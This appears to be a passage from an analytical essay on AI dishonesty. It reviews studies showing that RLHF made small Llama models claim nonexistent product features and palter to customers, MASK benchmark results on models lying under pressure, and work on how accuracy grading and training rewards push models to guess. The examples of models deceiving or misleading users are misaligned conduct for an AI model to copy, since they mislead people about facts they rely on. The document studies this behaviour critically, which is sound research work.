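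The two models were Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, small open models from Meta. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, had already trained them with RLHF, using feedback from a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, instead of from humans. The larger model simulated the customer, decided what to buy and chose the better of two conversations. The researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training. The simulated customer could not see the feature list either, so its rating could hardly depend on whether the chatbot described the features correctly.

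Liang and colleagues asked the model directly whether the product had the feature. It could answer only 1 for yes or 2 for no, and they took the probability of "yes" in the first token as its belief. To measure the claim, they had a language model classify whether the chatbot's reply to the customer described the feature as present, absent or uncertain.

### The Bullshit Index

The Bullshit Index measures how closely claims follow beliefs over many statements:

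BI = 1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it claimed were true, and μ₀ is its average belief in those it claimed were false. σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and q is the share of statements it claimed were true. r is an ordinary correlation in which one variable has only two values.

Suppose a model's beliefs that four products have a feature are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it claims that the first two have the feature and the others don't, then μ₁ is 0.85, μ₀ is 0.15, σ is about 0.354 and q is 0.5. This makes r about 0.99 and the index about 0.01. Other claims about the same four products give very different results:

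| Claims, in order of belief | r | Bullshit Index |
|---|---|---|
| true, true, false, false | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| true, true, true, false | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| true, false, true, false | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| false, false, true, true | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| true, true, true, true | undefined | undefined |

The consistent liar in the fourth row has an index as low as that of the honest model in the first row, because a liar's claims also depend on his beliefs, only in reverse. The index therefore separates lying from bullshit, as Frankfurt did, and the sign of r separates the liar from the honest speaker. A model that sincerely repeats a misconception also gets a low index, since its claim matches its belief. In principle, then, the index can distinguish a competence gap from indifference, unlike a test that only marks answers right or wrong.

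The last row has no value because a correlation needs variation in both quantities, and the claims never vary. This gap is awkward because the claims of a model that says yes to everything obviously don't depend on its beliefs.

### What changed after RLHF

The table gives the share of replies that claimed the cheapest product had the requested feature.

| Entry in the list | Llama-3-8b before RLHF | Llama-3-8b after | Llama-2-7b before RLHF | Llama-2-7b after |
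|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

The second row is the closest to ordinary hallucination, because the model lacks the fact. Llama-3-8b described the feature to the customer as unspecified or uncertain 62.3% of the time before RLHF and 9.7% of the time afterwards, although the list still showed that the information was missing.

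For Llama-3-8b, the association between the list entry and the claim, measured by Cramér's V on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.575 to 0.269. The Bullshit Index, which Liang and colleagues calculated on the original scenarios, rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355).

They also report that RLHF increased unfounded claims more when the feature was unspecified than when it was absent. This is true of the odds, which rose about 21-fold and 16-fold respectively. But the rates rose about fourfold when the feature was unspecified and almost sixfold when it was absent, so I would not conclude much from the difference.

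A language model checked the replies for four kinds of bullshit, and all four became more common in the shop scenarios after RLHF. The largest increase, 57.8 percentage points, was in paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements that leave out something important. In one example, a customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. The trained model recommended the cheapest one, whose filter type was unspecified, as an option that "may" meet the requirement. It mentioned a more expensive vacuum as another good choice but left out that this one had the filter.

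Paltering also became more harmful to customers after RLHF. Liang and colleagues scored each purchase from −1, for a product without the required feature, to 1, for the cheapest product that had it. Other things being equal, paltering was associated with a score about 0.49 lower before RLHF and 0.89 lower after it.

### Confusion or lost commitment

Liang and colleagues argue that RLHF made the models "uncommitted to reporting" the truth rather than confused about it. Confusion could also have produced these results. If training had damaged the models' ability to read the feature list, they would have believed their own false claims.

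The study's main evidence comes from comparing the models' claims with their beliefs. RLHF made the models claim the feature much more often, even when they gave it a low probability under direct questioning. If the models had been confused, their belief in the feature would have risen along with their claims, and the index could have stayed low. The result fits Anthropic's 2022 calibration tests, in which RLHF seemed to preserve the information behind a model's confidence.

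The weakest part of the argument is how it measures belief. The measure comes from one token, which the model gives in answer to a question asked outside the sales conversation. A model might read the list correctly when asked a short question about one entry, yet lose track of the list while writing a long reply. The question also has no "not specified" option, so the measure suits the unspecified condition poorly. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities may not capture all of a model's uncertainty. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) uses a finer measure, in which a model rates separately how defensible its answer is and how likely that answer is to be true, but this relies on the model's self-report.

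The worked example also shows a second problem with the index. In the second row of the table, the model denies only the statement it believes least, so its claims follow the order of its beliefs perfectly, but its threshold for saying yes is very low. The index is still 0.35, because three of the four claims are the same. Part of the rise of 0.285 could therefore reflect a lower threshold for saying yes, with the claims still depending on belief.

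A high index can also come from either constant optimism or random claims, but the rates in the shop experiment separate the two. A model that answered at random would often deny features that were present. Llama-3-8b did this less after RLHF, in 1.2% of cases instead of 3.7%, and nearly all its new errors favoured the product. It still claimed the feature more often when it was present (97.8% of cases) than when it was absent (67.9%), but this gap of 30 points was down from 76 before RLHF. The model became much less sensitive to the truth, but not completely indifferent to it.

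Liang and colleagues also calculated the index for two commercial models, using BullshitEval, their set of 2,400 scenarios for 100 kinds of AI assistant. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.952 and GPT-4o scored 0.987, which looks like almost total indifference. These scores mean much less than they seem to. The researchers used only scenarios whose prompts stated a drawback of the product, so the models should have believed in the drawback nearly every time. If belief hardly varies, it can't correlate with anything, and the index will be close to 1 even for a fairly honest model. (The correlations printed beside the scores are also about ten times too large to match them, probably because of a misplaced decimal point.)

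The results on the four kinds of bullshit have a separate weakness, which is that the 1,200 people who judged a sample of replies barely agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, ranged from 0.18 for empty rhetoric and unverified claims down to 0.03 for weasel words. The AI judge matched the majority verdict in 70–90% of cases, but a majority verdict is weak evidence when people disagree this much. A second group agreed with the judge far more often, but only after reading its reasoning. This weakness doesn't affect the results on claims about product features, because those claims can be checked against the list.

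It is less clear how far the findings extend beyond the shop. Both models are small and were already old by 2026, and they were trained on the same kind of sales conversation that the researchers tested. RLHF also made the four kinds of bullshit more common outside the shop, but by much less. The increase was 8–10 points on BullshitEval and 4–10 points on political questions, compared with 27–58 points in the shop.

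Incentives in the prompt can have a similar effect without further training. When Liang and colleagues told commercial models to serve both the user and a company with competing interests, unverified claims rose by about 26 points in GPT-4o-mini and 27 in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Asking the models to reason first did not reliably help, and it increased empty rhetoric by 21 points in GPT-4o-mini.

### Ratings after the purchase

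The earlier experiment in *RLHS* gives the best evidence about what caused the change. When simulated customers rated the chatbot right after the conversation, their satisfaction rose throughout training, while the real value of their purchases fell until, on average, they would have been better off buying nothing.

Liang and colleagues then changed when the rating took place. The simulated customer bought a product, learned whether it had the required feature, and only then rated the conversation. Satisfaction and the value of the purchases now rose together. When a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, one model trained this way said that none of the three televisions had it, while the model trained on immediate ratings had claimed that two did.

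Real people made better purchases and were more satisfied with the chatbot trained on delayed ratings. The effect also extended beyond shopping to TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where the model trained on immediate ratings did worse than the original model and the one trained on delayed ratings did better.

Both versions learned from a rater's approval, but approval led to false claims only when the raters had no way to find out what was true. This supports the argument of *The Polite Liar* in such cases, but it also shows that RLHF can reward truth if the raters learn the consequences of an answer. Liang and colleagues recommend this method as a remedy for machine bullshit. It is easier to apply to a purchase than to a historical date, because a customer soon discovers a missing feature, while a wrong date may never cause any trouble.

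### Separating honesty from accuracy

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compared claims with beliefs in a much wider range of models. They point out that many supposed tests of honesty measure accuracy, so a model can appear more honest just by learning more facts. In their terms, a model is accurate if its belief matches the truth, and it lies if its statement contradicts its belief and is meant to make someone accept a falsehood.

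MASK has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each concerns a checkable claim, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The researchers first give the model a prompt that pressures it to say something false, for example by having it continue a draft that contains a falsehood or speak for an organisation that would prefer to hide a fact. They then ask about the same claim three times in a neutral way, usually with further questions to check for consistency. If the answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. An AI judge extracts the claim from each reply. In a sample of 150 examples, the final verdicts agreed with human labels 86.4% of the time.

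Of the ten models whose rates the paper lists, Grok 2 lied most often (63% of examples) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often (26.6%). GPT-4o lied in 44.5%. No model was clearly honest in more than 46% of examples, because models also often evaded the question or had no consistent belief.

A competence gap cannot explain most of these falsehoods, since the same model gave a different answer when it was not under pressure to give a false one. GPT-4o could often identify its false statements. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked whether its earlier statement was true, its answer matched their label in 83.6% of cases.

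Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Ren and colleagues infer that a high honesty score comes mainly from design and fine-tuning choices. MASK doesn't compare models before and after RLHF, so it cannot confirm that training for approval caused the dishonesty, but it does show that learning more facts doesn't eliminate it.

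### Later scores and their limits

Some later models do far better. On the public leaderboard that the data company Scale AI runs with a private part of the benchmark, the honesty score is the percentage of examples in which a model does not lie. Scale AI's *MASK* listed these scores in September 2025:

| Model | Honesty score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 95.3 |
| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning | 87.9 |
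| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 82.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.3 |
| GPT-4o | 60.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental | 55.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 44.5 |

The best score at that time was 96.1, and by October 2026 the best on Scale Labs' *MASK* was 96.3. Newer models are not always more honest. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, which draws on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports rates of 95.4% for that model, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

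*Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of results from an independent replication, reports a similar split in seven models released after the original paper. Most fit the earlier pattern, in which models trained with more computing power lie more. Two were much more honest than expected, and they were also among the most accurate. Capability and post-training therefore don't inevitably make models dishonest under pressure.

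The largest improvement is harder to interpret because the grading changed. In 2025 xAI's coding model Grok Code Fast 1 had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, which *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* notes was above the company's own limit of 50%. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* reports 0.67%, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports 1.90%. But the company had stopped counting a false statement as a lie if the model was obviously playing a role. That change is reasonable, but it may account for some of the improvement. The same two cards report almost no sycophancy. When users gave misleading information, Grok 4.5's accuracy fell by only 0.01%, and Grok 4.6 scored 0.04%.

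A model can also score well on MASK while producing the kind of bullshit that did the most harm in the shop. The benchmark counts a model as not lying if it evades the question or has no consistent belief, which happens in roughly 25–35% of examples. In a discussion of *The MASK Benchmark* on the forum LessWrong, one of its creators explains that lies of omission also count as evasion, although they manipulate what the user believes. The vacuum-cleaner recommendation, which left out the one fact the customer needed, might therefore not count as a lie.

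MASK also cannot distinguish lying from indifference to truth. Nearly all its prompts push the model to say something false, so a model that said whatever its prompt seemed to favour would appear to lie consistently. If the prompts all pushed towards the truth, the same model would appear perfectly honest. With equal numbers of both, its claims would be unrelated to its beliefs, and its Bullshit Index would be close to 1. A benchmark that included both kinds of prompt could distinguish lying from indifference, and MASK's method of measuring belief would work well for it.

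In *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026) compared how much three models reasoned before answering 210 multiple-choice questions when told to play a truth-teller, a liar or a bullshitter with no regard for truth. They expected the bullshitter to need the least reasoning, since it doesn't have to work out the right answer. Instead, all three models reasoned the least when playing the truth-teller.

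This result counts against the idea that disregarding the truth is easiest for a model, at least when it is told to do so. But a model told to be a bullshitter has to work out how to play one. The shop assistant was not told to, and after RLHF it may have needed no extra reasoning to tell a customer that an oven had a button.

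## How grading by accuracy rewards guessing

The shop chatbot learned to make false claims because its raters could not check them. Tests with an answer key avoid that problem because they give points only for correct answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that these tests still encourage models to make things up, because nearly all the tests score a wrong answer at least as high as "I don't know".

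Kalai and colleagues compare a language model to a student taking an exam. A student who doesn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question guesses, and on a written question she may bluff. Her bluff is often more specific than anything she knows, such as "30 September" when she could honestly say only "some time in autumn". Outside school she learns that bluffing has consequences, because people notice when she gets their birthdays wrong. Developers judge language models mainly by exams, so the models are, in their phrase, always in "test-taking" mode.

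Students guess to get marks, but a model's habits come from its training. Test scores could affect those habits if post-training rewards only correct answers, or if a company trains several versions of a model and keeps the one that scores best on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. It is easy to prove that the scoring favours guessing, but much harder to show that it caused the models to guess.

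### Why abstaining never wins

Accuracy grading gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model that is 30% sure of an answer earns 0.3 points on average by giving it and nothing by abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues prove that, whatever a model believes about the answer, at least one guess has a higher expected score than abstaining. They assume that the number of possible responses is finite, that at least one response earns the point, and that no abstention does. The expected score of each response is the probability that it is correct. These probabilities add up to at least 1, so at least one response has an expected score above zero, while every abstention scores zero. The proof also covers models that can search the web, because a guess still has a higher expected score than "I don't know" when a search finds nothing useful.

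The proof shows that accuracy grading rewards guessing, but not by how much, and the size of the reward varies a lot between tests. A model that guesses at random on 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions gains about 250 points. If it guesses at 1,000 unknown birthdays, it gains about three. Accuracy grading therefore rewards guessing strongly on multiple-choice tests and only slightly on the open questions that produce the best-known hallucinations. A model could learn a general habit of answering from tests where guessing earns many points and apply it to birthdays, but the proof doesn't show that this happens.

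### What a wrong answer should cost

Now suppose that a wrong answer loses one point. The model that is 30% sure has a 30% chance of gaining a point and a 70% chance of losing one, so its expected score is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 if it answers and zero if it abstains. It does better to abstain.

More generally, if a model is right with probability *p* and an error costs *k* points, answering has an expected score of

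*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*, an examiner should therefore set the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*). The table shows the penalty for four thresholds and the average score two models would get by answering.

| Confidence threshold | Penalty for an error | Model that is 30% sure | Model that is 80% sure |
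|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives the penalty for the 75% threshold as 2. Its formula gives 0.75/0.25 = 3. With a penalty of 2, answering would be worthwhile at any confidence above 67%.

An examiner can get the same effect by giving partial credit for abstentions. At the 75% threshold, the prompts in the Nature version of the paper give 1 point for a right answer, 0.75 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and multiplying by 4 gives 1, 0 and −3, which are the scores under the scheme that penalises wrong answers, so the two schemes always favour the same choice.

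Kalai and colleagues point out that some human exams already penalise errors, or used to, including India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams, the contests of the Mathematical Association of America, and older versions of the American SAT. On a question with five options, deducting a quarter of a point for a wrong answer makes a blind guess worth zero points on average, since 1/5 − (4/5 × 1/4) = 0.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold for answering in each question, in the benchmarks that developers already compete on instead of in separate hallucination tests. When the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, raising it favours more cautious models. If the question states the penalty, a single model can be the best at every threshold by answering when its confidence exceeds the threshold and abstaining otherwise. They call this behavioural calibration. Evaluators can check for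 it by comparing a model's right and wrong answers across thresholds, without asking how confident the model is.

Cheng-Kuang Wu and colleagues had already put scoring rules into prompts in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025). In one setting, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8, so if refusing earns nothing, a model should answer only when it is more than 89% sure. In another, a right answer earned 8 points and a wrong one lost 1, so even a blind guess among four options is worth 1.25 points on average, which is always better than refusing.

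### What benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks to see how common accuracy grading is, and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. These included GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, and SWE-bench, in which a model must fix faults in real software and earns credit only if its fix passes the tests. On SWE-bench, a model that reports it can't find the fault scores the same as one that submits a useless fix.

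The exception was WildBench, in which a language model rates answers on a scale from 1 to 10. An abstention can earn partial credit, but Kalai and colleagues think it may still score lower under the grading instructions than a passable answer that contains hallucinations. Three of the other nine benchmarks also use language models as graders. These graders sometimes mark convincing wrong answers as correct, which rewards bluffing even more than the proof assumes.

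OpenAI's SimpleQA results show how much the ranking of two models can depend on the scoring rule. On accuracy alone, o4-mini (24% right, 75% wrong) narrowly beats gpt-5-thinking-mini (22% right, 26% wrong). The table gives the average score per question that the same answers would earn under different penalties for errors.

| Penalty for an error | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
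| 1 | −0.51 | −0.04 |
| 3 | −2.01 | −0.56 |
| 9 | −6.51 | −2.12 |

For every 100 questions, o4-mini gave 51 more answers than gpt-5-thinking-mini, and about 2 of them were right if the two models had learned the same facts. A company that cares only about accuracy would still prefer o4-mini despite its 49 extra errors, but a penalty of about 0.04 points per error is enough to put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. With a penalty of one point per error, both models score below zero, though OpenAI had not told them about any penalty.

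### Telling models the stakes

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether models guess less when the prompt states the penalty for a wrong answer, which they call an open rubric. They gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models of late 2025: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5 (listed as GPT-5.2 in the notes accompanying the code), xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In one condition, each model saw only the question. In the others, it also saw a scoring rule equivalent to a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9 points. Because the models saw no penalty in the question-only condition, the researchers collected those answers once and scored them under each rule.

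Stating a one-point penalty raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. More abstention alone would not have raised the scores. If GPT-5 had replaced a random half of its answers with "I don't know", its score would have fallen to about 0.025, because it would have lost right and wrong answers in equal proportion. To reach 0.18, it must have withheld mainly wrong answers, unless the longer prompt helped it recall more facts. GPT-5 therefore had some signal of which answers were doubtful, and it used that signal more when the prompt stated a penalty.

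Part of the improvement may have come from the invitation to abstain, since the bare question didn't mention abstaining. But the invitation can't explain all of it, because *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) found that all four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose.

The models did not abstain enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, every model scored below zero, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have outscored them all. Their scores also put an upper limit on the share of their answers that were right. The limits in the table are for a model that answered every question. If a model abstained on some, an even smaller share of its answers was right.

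| Model | Score at penalty 3 | Most answers that can have been right | Score at penalty 9 | Most answers that can have been right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | 74% | −1.50 | 75% |
| GPT-5 | −0.31 | 67% | −1.34 | 77% |
| Grok 4 | −0.17 | 71% | −1.19 | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | 70% | −1.01 | 80% |

At a penalty of 9, a model should give only answers that are more than 90% likely to be right, but at least a fifth of each model's answers were wrong. Gemini 3 Pro nearly broke even at a penalty of 3 but had the worst score of the four models at a penalty of 9, so doing well at one penalty does not guarantee doing well at another.

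Kalai and colleagues also tried asking each question twice and recording an abstention if the two answers disagreed. This consistency check reduced errors but also lowered ordinary accuracy. Suppose a model gives the right date 60% of the time and otherwise picks a wrong date that it never repeats. It gives the right date twice in a row only 36% of the time, so the check lowers its accuracy from 0.60 to 0.36. But the check also removes all its errors, so with a one-point penalty for each error, its score rises from 0.20 to 0.36. A developer who competes on accuracy would still have a good reason to leave the check out. Like semantic entropy, the check misses a misconception that the model repeats.

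### Habit, overconfidence or a failure to apply the rule

The open-rubric results suggest that some hallucination results from a model's policy about when to guess. A stated penalty could not have improved GPT-5's score in this way if the model had no information about which of its answers were doubtful. The prompt also changed how much this signal of doubt affected the answers, so they were not wholly indifferent to it.

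The negative scores suggest that the models are also overconfident. A model that gives its answer a 95% chance of being right will answer even when the penalty for an error is 9 points, and if it is actually right only 75% of the time, it will lose many points. If so, much of the remaining error is a competence gap in estimating how likely an answer is to be right, which changing the scoring rule alone would not fix.

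The models might instead have had reasonable estimates of their confidence but failed to compare them with the threshold. Moon tested for this failure in 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a 75% threshold, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% reduced abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the extra line and by 5.5 points without it, although a higher threshold should never make a model answer more.

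Moon then removed the need for models to estimate their confidence. Moon showed each model one of its own answers, the probability that it was correct and the scoring rule, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The models averaged 0.037 on Moon's measure of how well their decisions followed the threshold, where 1 is perfect compliance and 0 means ignoring the threshold. Some models also gave weight to their own opinion of the answer, which makes the result harder to interpret, but overconfidence alone can hardly explain a score this low.

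The small models contained information that would have helped them decide when to answer. Moon asked each model whether its answer was true, corrected the resulting probabilities against known answers, and released an answer only if its corrected probability was above the threshold. With a threshold of 50%, this procedure answered 46% of the questions, got 71% of those right and scored about 0.18 points per question. Without the procedure, the same models, given the "I abstain" line, answered only 7% and scored about 0.05, so in this case they were far too cautious rather than overconfident. The procedure was less reliable when Moon corrected the probabilities on one set of questions and used them on another, and at the 75% threshold it could do worse than abstaining on every question.

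These experiments don't show why the four large models scored below zero, since those models responded to the threshold and the small ones barely did. But other tests of larger models point to a similar difficulty in applying the rule. Moon reports that in Wu and colleagues' experiments, leading models refused more often as the penalty grew but still made poor choices. The models did better when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score. Moon also cites Kumaran and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when told to answer if its confidence was above 10%. If overconfidence were the only problem, the model would have answered nearly all of them.

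Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer and that they could abstain. The questions came from a medical exam, a set of school mathematics problems and GPQA. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong, almost regardless of the penalty. At 100 points per error, a model that gets 10% wrong and the rest right scores −9.1 per question on average.

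Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that prompts cannot override training that rewarded any answer over none. This is too strong as a general claim, because a one-point penalty in the prompt clearly changed how GPT-5 and Grok 4 responded on SimpleQA. The results may differ because some of the models were older, or because the questions were of a different kind. A model can detect from an obscure name that it lacks a fact, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with Michael Batkin, but a mathematics problem it will get wrong may look as familiar as one it will get right. Nobody has tested whether the kind of question explains the difference by giving the same models both kinds under the same rule.

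### Whether users want models that abstain

In *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* (Live Science, first published in The Conversation), Wei Xing (2025) accepts the diagnosis but doubts that companies will adopt the remedy. Xing argues that many users would leave if ChatGPT said "I don't know" to even 30% of questions. Xing saw a similar reaction in an air-quality project in Salt Lake City, where people paid less attention to the displays when they flagged uncertain measurements, and preferred confident readings even when these later proved inaccurate.

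Xing calls 30% a conservative estimate based on the paper's analysis, but the paper doesn't support it. The paper's 20% figure is a hypothetical about birthdays, and the paper did not measure what people ask ChatGPT. The 52% abstention rate of gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA doesn't support the estimate either, since most everyday questions are easier than the ones on that test.

The broader point about users is plausible and fits the shop experiments, in which customers rated honest answers higher only if they already knew what they had bought. Users may therefore tolerate a model declining to answer on subjects where they soon discover mistakes, but resent it where they never discover them. If so, commercial pressure gives companies a second reason to reward guessing, and new benchmarks would not remove that pressure.

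Xing also argues that a model that accounts for uncertainty needs much more computing power, because it has to generate and compare several answers. The consistency check does double the number of queries, but not every method needs more than one answer, since Haiku declined the question about Batkin in a single run. Xing accepts that the extra computation would be worthwhile in medicine, finance or supply chains, where an error can cost far more than the computation does.

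### When nobody states the stakes

An open rubric gives the model the penalty for an error, but people who ask a chatbot for a birthday seldom specify one. They would also disagree about how large it should be, since a wrong date might spoil a greeting card for one person and a legal document for another. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm, which depends on the question, the application and the user. They suggest arbitrary thresholds as a practical substitute in tests.

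A company that runs a medical chatbot could put a threshold in the system message, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. Moon's results suggest the threshold might have little effect, at least on small models. When Moon stated the 75% threshold as a three-point penalty, the models abstained on 24% of questions. They abstained on 55% when a line told them to say "I don't know" if they did not know the answer, with no penalty or threshold. This kind of plain instruction is not reliable either, since DeepSeek-V3 gave a birthday even though the prompt asked for one only "if you know".

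Without any instruction, a model follows the default it learned in training. For most users, the relevant result of the open-rubric experiment is therefore the score on bare questions, where GPT-5 gave about 5 more right answers than wrong ones per 100 questions. Better benchmarks would help these users only if developers responded by changing the default. A model could instead learn to abstain when it sees a scoring rule and keep guessing when it doesn't.

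Grading answers only as right, wrong or abstaining also leaves out much of what people do when they are unsure. Someone who remembers only that a birthday is in autumn can say so, which is more useful than saying nothing and less likely to be wrong than guessing a date. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that three categories are still better than two.

### Whether the incentive caused the behaviour

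The most serious gap in the argument is that an incentive to guess does not prove that models guess because of it. In OpenAI's post about the preprint, Kalai and colleagues write that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Santosh Vempala, who presented the work in a December 2025 talk, described it as "entirely theoretical". The Nature version added the open-rubric experiment, but that experiment changes the prompt given to a finished model, so it can't show what the model's training rewarded.

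Other causes could also make models guess. A base model already answers when it lacks a fact, because the documents it imitates usually give an answer, and raters may prefer a confident answer to an honest refusal. The SimpleQA comparison also counts against a strong version of the claim. OpenAI faced the same leaderboards when it released o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, but o4-mini almost never abstained and gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained half the time. Accuracy grading evidently doesn't force a company to build a model that guesses, although gpt-5-thinking-mini scored two points lower on accuracy.

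The case is stronger for one common kind of post-training, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers. As Mohamadi and colleagues describe it, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. Because this scoring rule is part of training, the argument doesn't depend on leaderboards influencing developers. They also cite several studies that found models abstained less after such training. But developers use it mostly for tasks with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics, and a habit of guessing learned on those tasks might not explain why models invent facts such as birthdays.

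Three of the paper's four authors, Kalai, Nachum and Zhang, worked at OpenAI, while Vempala was at Georgia Tech. Attributing hallucination to benchmarks that the whole field shares is convenient for a company, since its own training decisions matter at least as much. The affiliation does not affect the proofs, and OpenAI did publish o4-mini's 75% error rate. But it is a reason to look for independent evidence that the scoring rule changes what models learn. Researchers can get that evidence by training the same model with and without a penalty for wrong answers.

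## What happens when training penalises wrong answers

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a scoring rule causes guessing. They trained copies of the same model on the same questions and changed only the reward for abstaining. Since the copies start with the same knowledge, if one ends up giving far fewer false answers without giving more right ones, missing knowledge alone did not cause the others' false answers.

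### One model under two rewards

Both rewards gave 1 point for a right answer and took away 1 for a wrong one. The two-way reward also took away a point for "I don't know". The three-way reward gave 0 for it, so answering was worthwhile only if the model was more than 50% sure.

In this kind of training, the model answers each question several times, and answers that score above the group's average become more likely. Suppose the model's attempts at Kalai's birthday are all wrong dates or abstentions. Under the two-way reward they all score −1, so the model learns nothing from them. Under the three-way reward the abstentions score higher than the wrong dates, so the model becomes more likely to abstain on such questions. If two of three attempts are right and the third is an abstention, the average under the three-way reward is 0.67, so the abstention, which scores 0, becomes less likely.

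Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG, a collection of factual questions, and tested on CRAG and three other collections. The table gives average results for Llama-3.1-8B, with and without retrieved documents.

| Documents | Version of the model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Before this training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| No | Two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| No | Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
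| Yes | Before this training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Yes | Two-way reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Yes | Three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Without documents, the three-way reward cut errors by 32.6 points from where the model started, and the share of right answers fell slightly. On balance the whole improvement came from abstaining. With documents, errors fell by 35.3 points, and about a fifth of that came from more right answers. (These are net changes. Some wrong answers may have become right while some right ones became abstentions.)

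The model mostly withheld answers that would have been wrong. If it had replaced a random 40% of its answers with "I don't know", only about 19% of its responses would have been right instead of 31%. It must therefore have had some signal of which answers were doubtful. Much of that signal probably existed before the training, because Wei and colleagues found that the original model already made fewer errors and abstained more often when they took its most common response out of several.

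The two-way reward had the opposite effect. Without documents, the model stopped abstaining, and about two thirds of its former abstentions became errors. This is direct evidence that a reward for accuracy can make a model guess, although it doesn't show which rewards were used to train DeepSeek-V3 or o4-mini.

### Setting the price of "I don't know"

Wei and colleagues also varied what an abstention earned. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention *a*, answering pays only when the chance of being right is above (1 + *a*)/2. Llama's behaviour on CRAG, with documents, moved in the direction that the formula predicts:

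| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same trade-off and finds that larger models lose less accuracy when abstaining earns a moderate reward.

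The three-way reward can also teach a model to abstain far too often. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, applied it to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, using questions from web searches. The model came to abstain on 83% of them, and its share of right answers fell from 23.0% to 11.9%. Early in training, in most groups of attempts that included an abstention, all the other answers were wrong, so abstaining nearly always looked like the better choice. Once a model abstains on everything, every attempt gets the same reward and the model stops learning. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap".

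Their remedy makes the reward depend on the group. If no attempt at a question is right, abstaining earns 1 and a wrong answer −1. If at least one attempt is right, abstaining costs as much as a mistake. They also begin with a stage in which part of the data rewards accuracy alone, so that the model learns to recall what it can before it learns to hold back. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the web-search questions and then tested it on other kinds too:

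| Questions | Right before | Right after | Wrong before | Wrong after | Abstained after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web searches | 38.7% | 42.7% | 55.3% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
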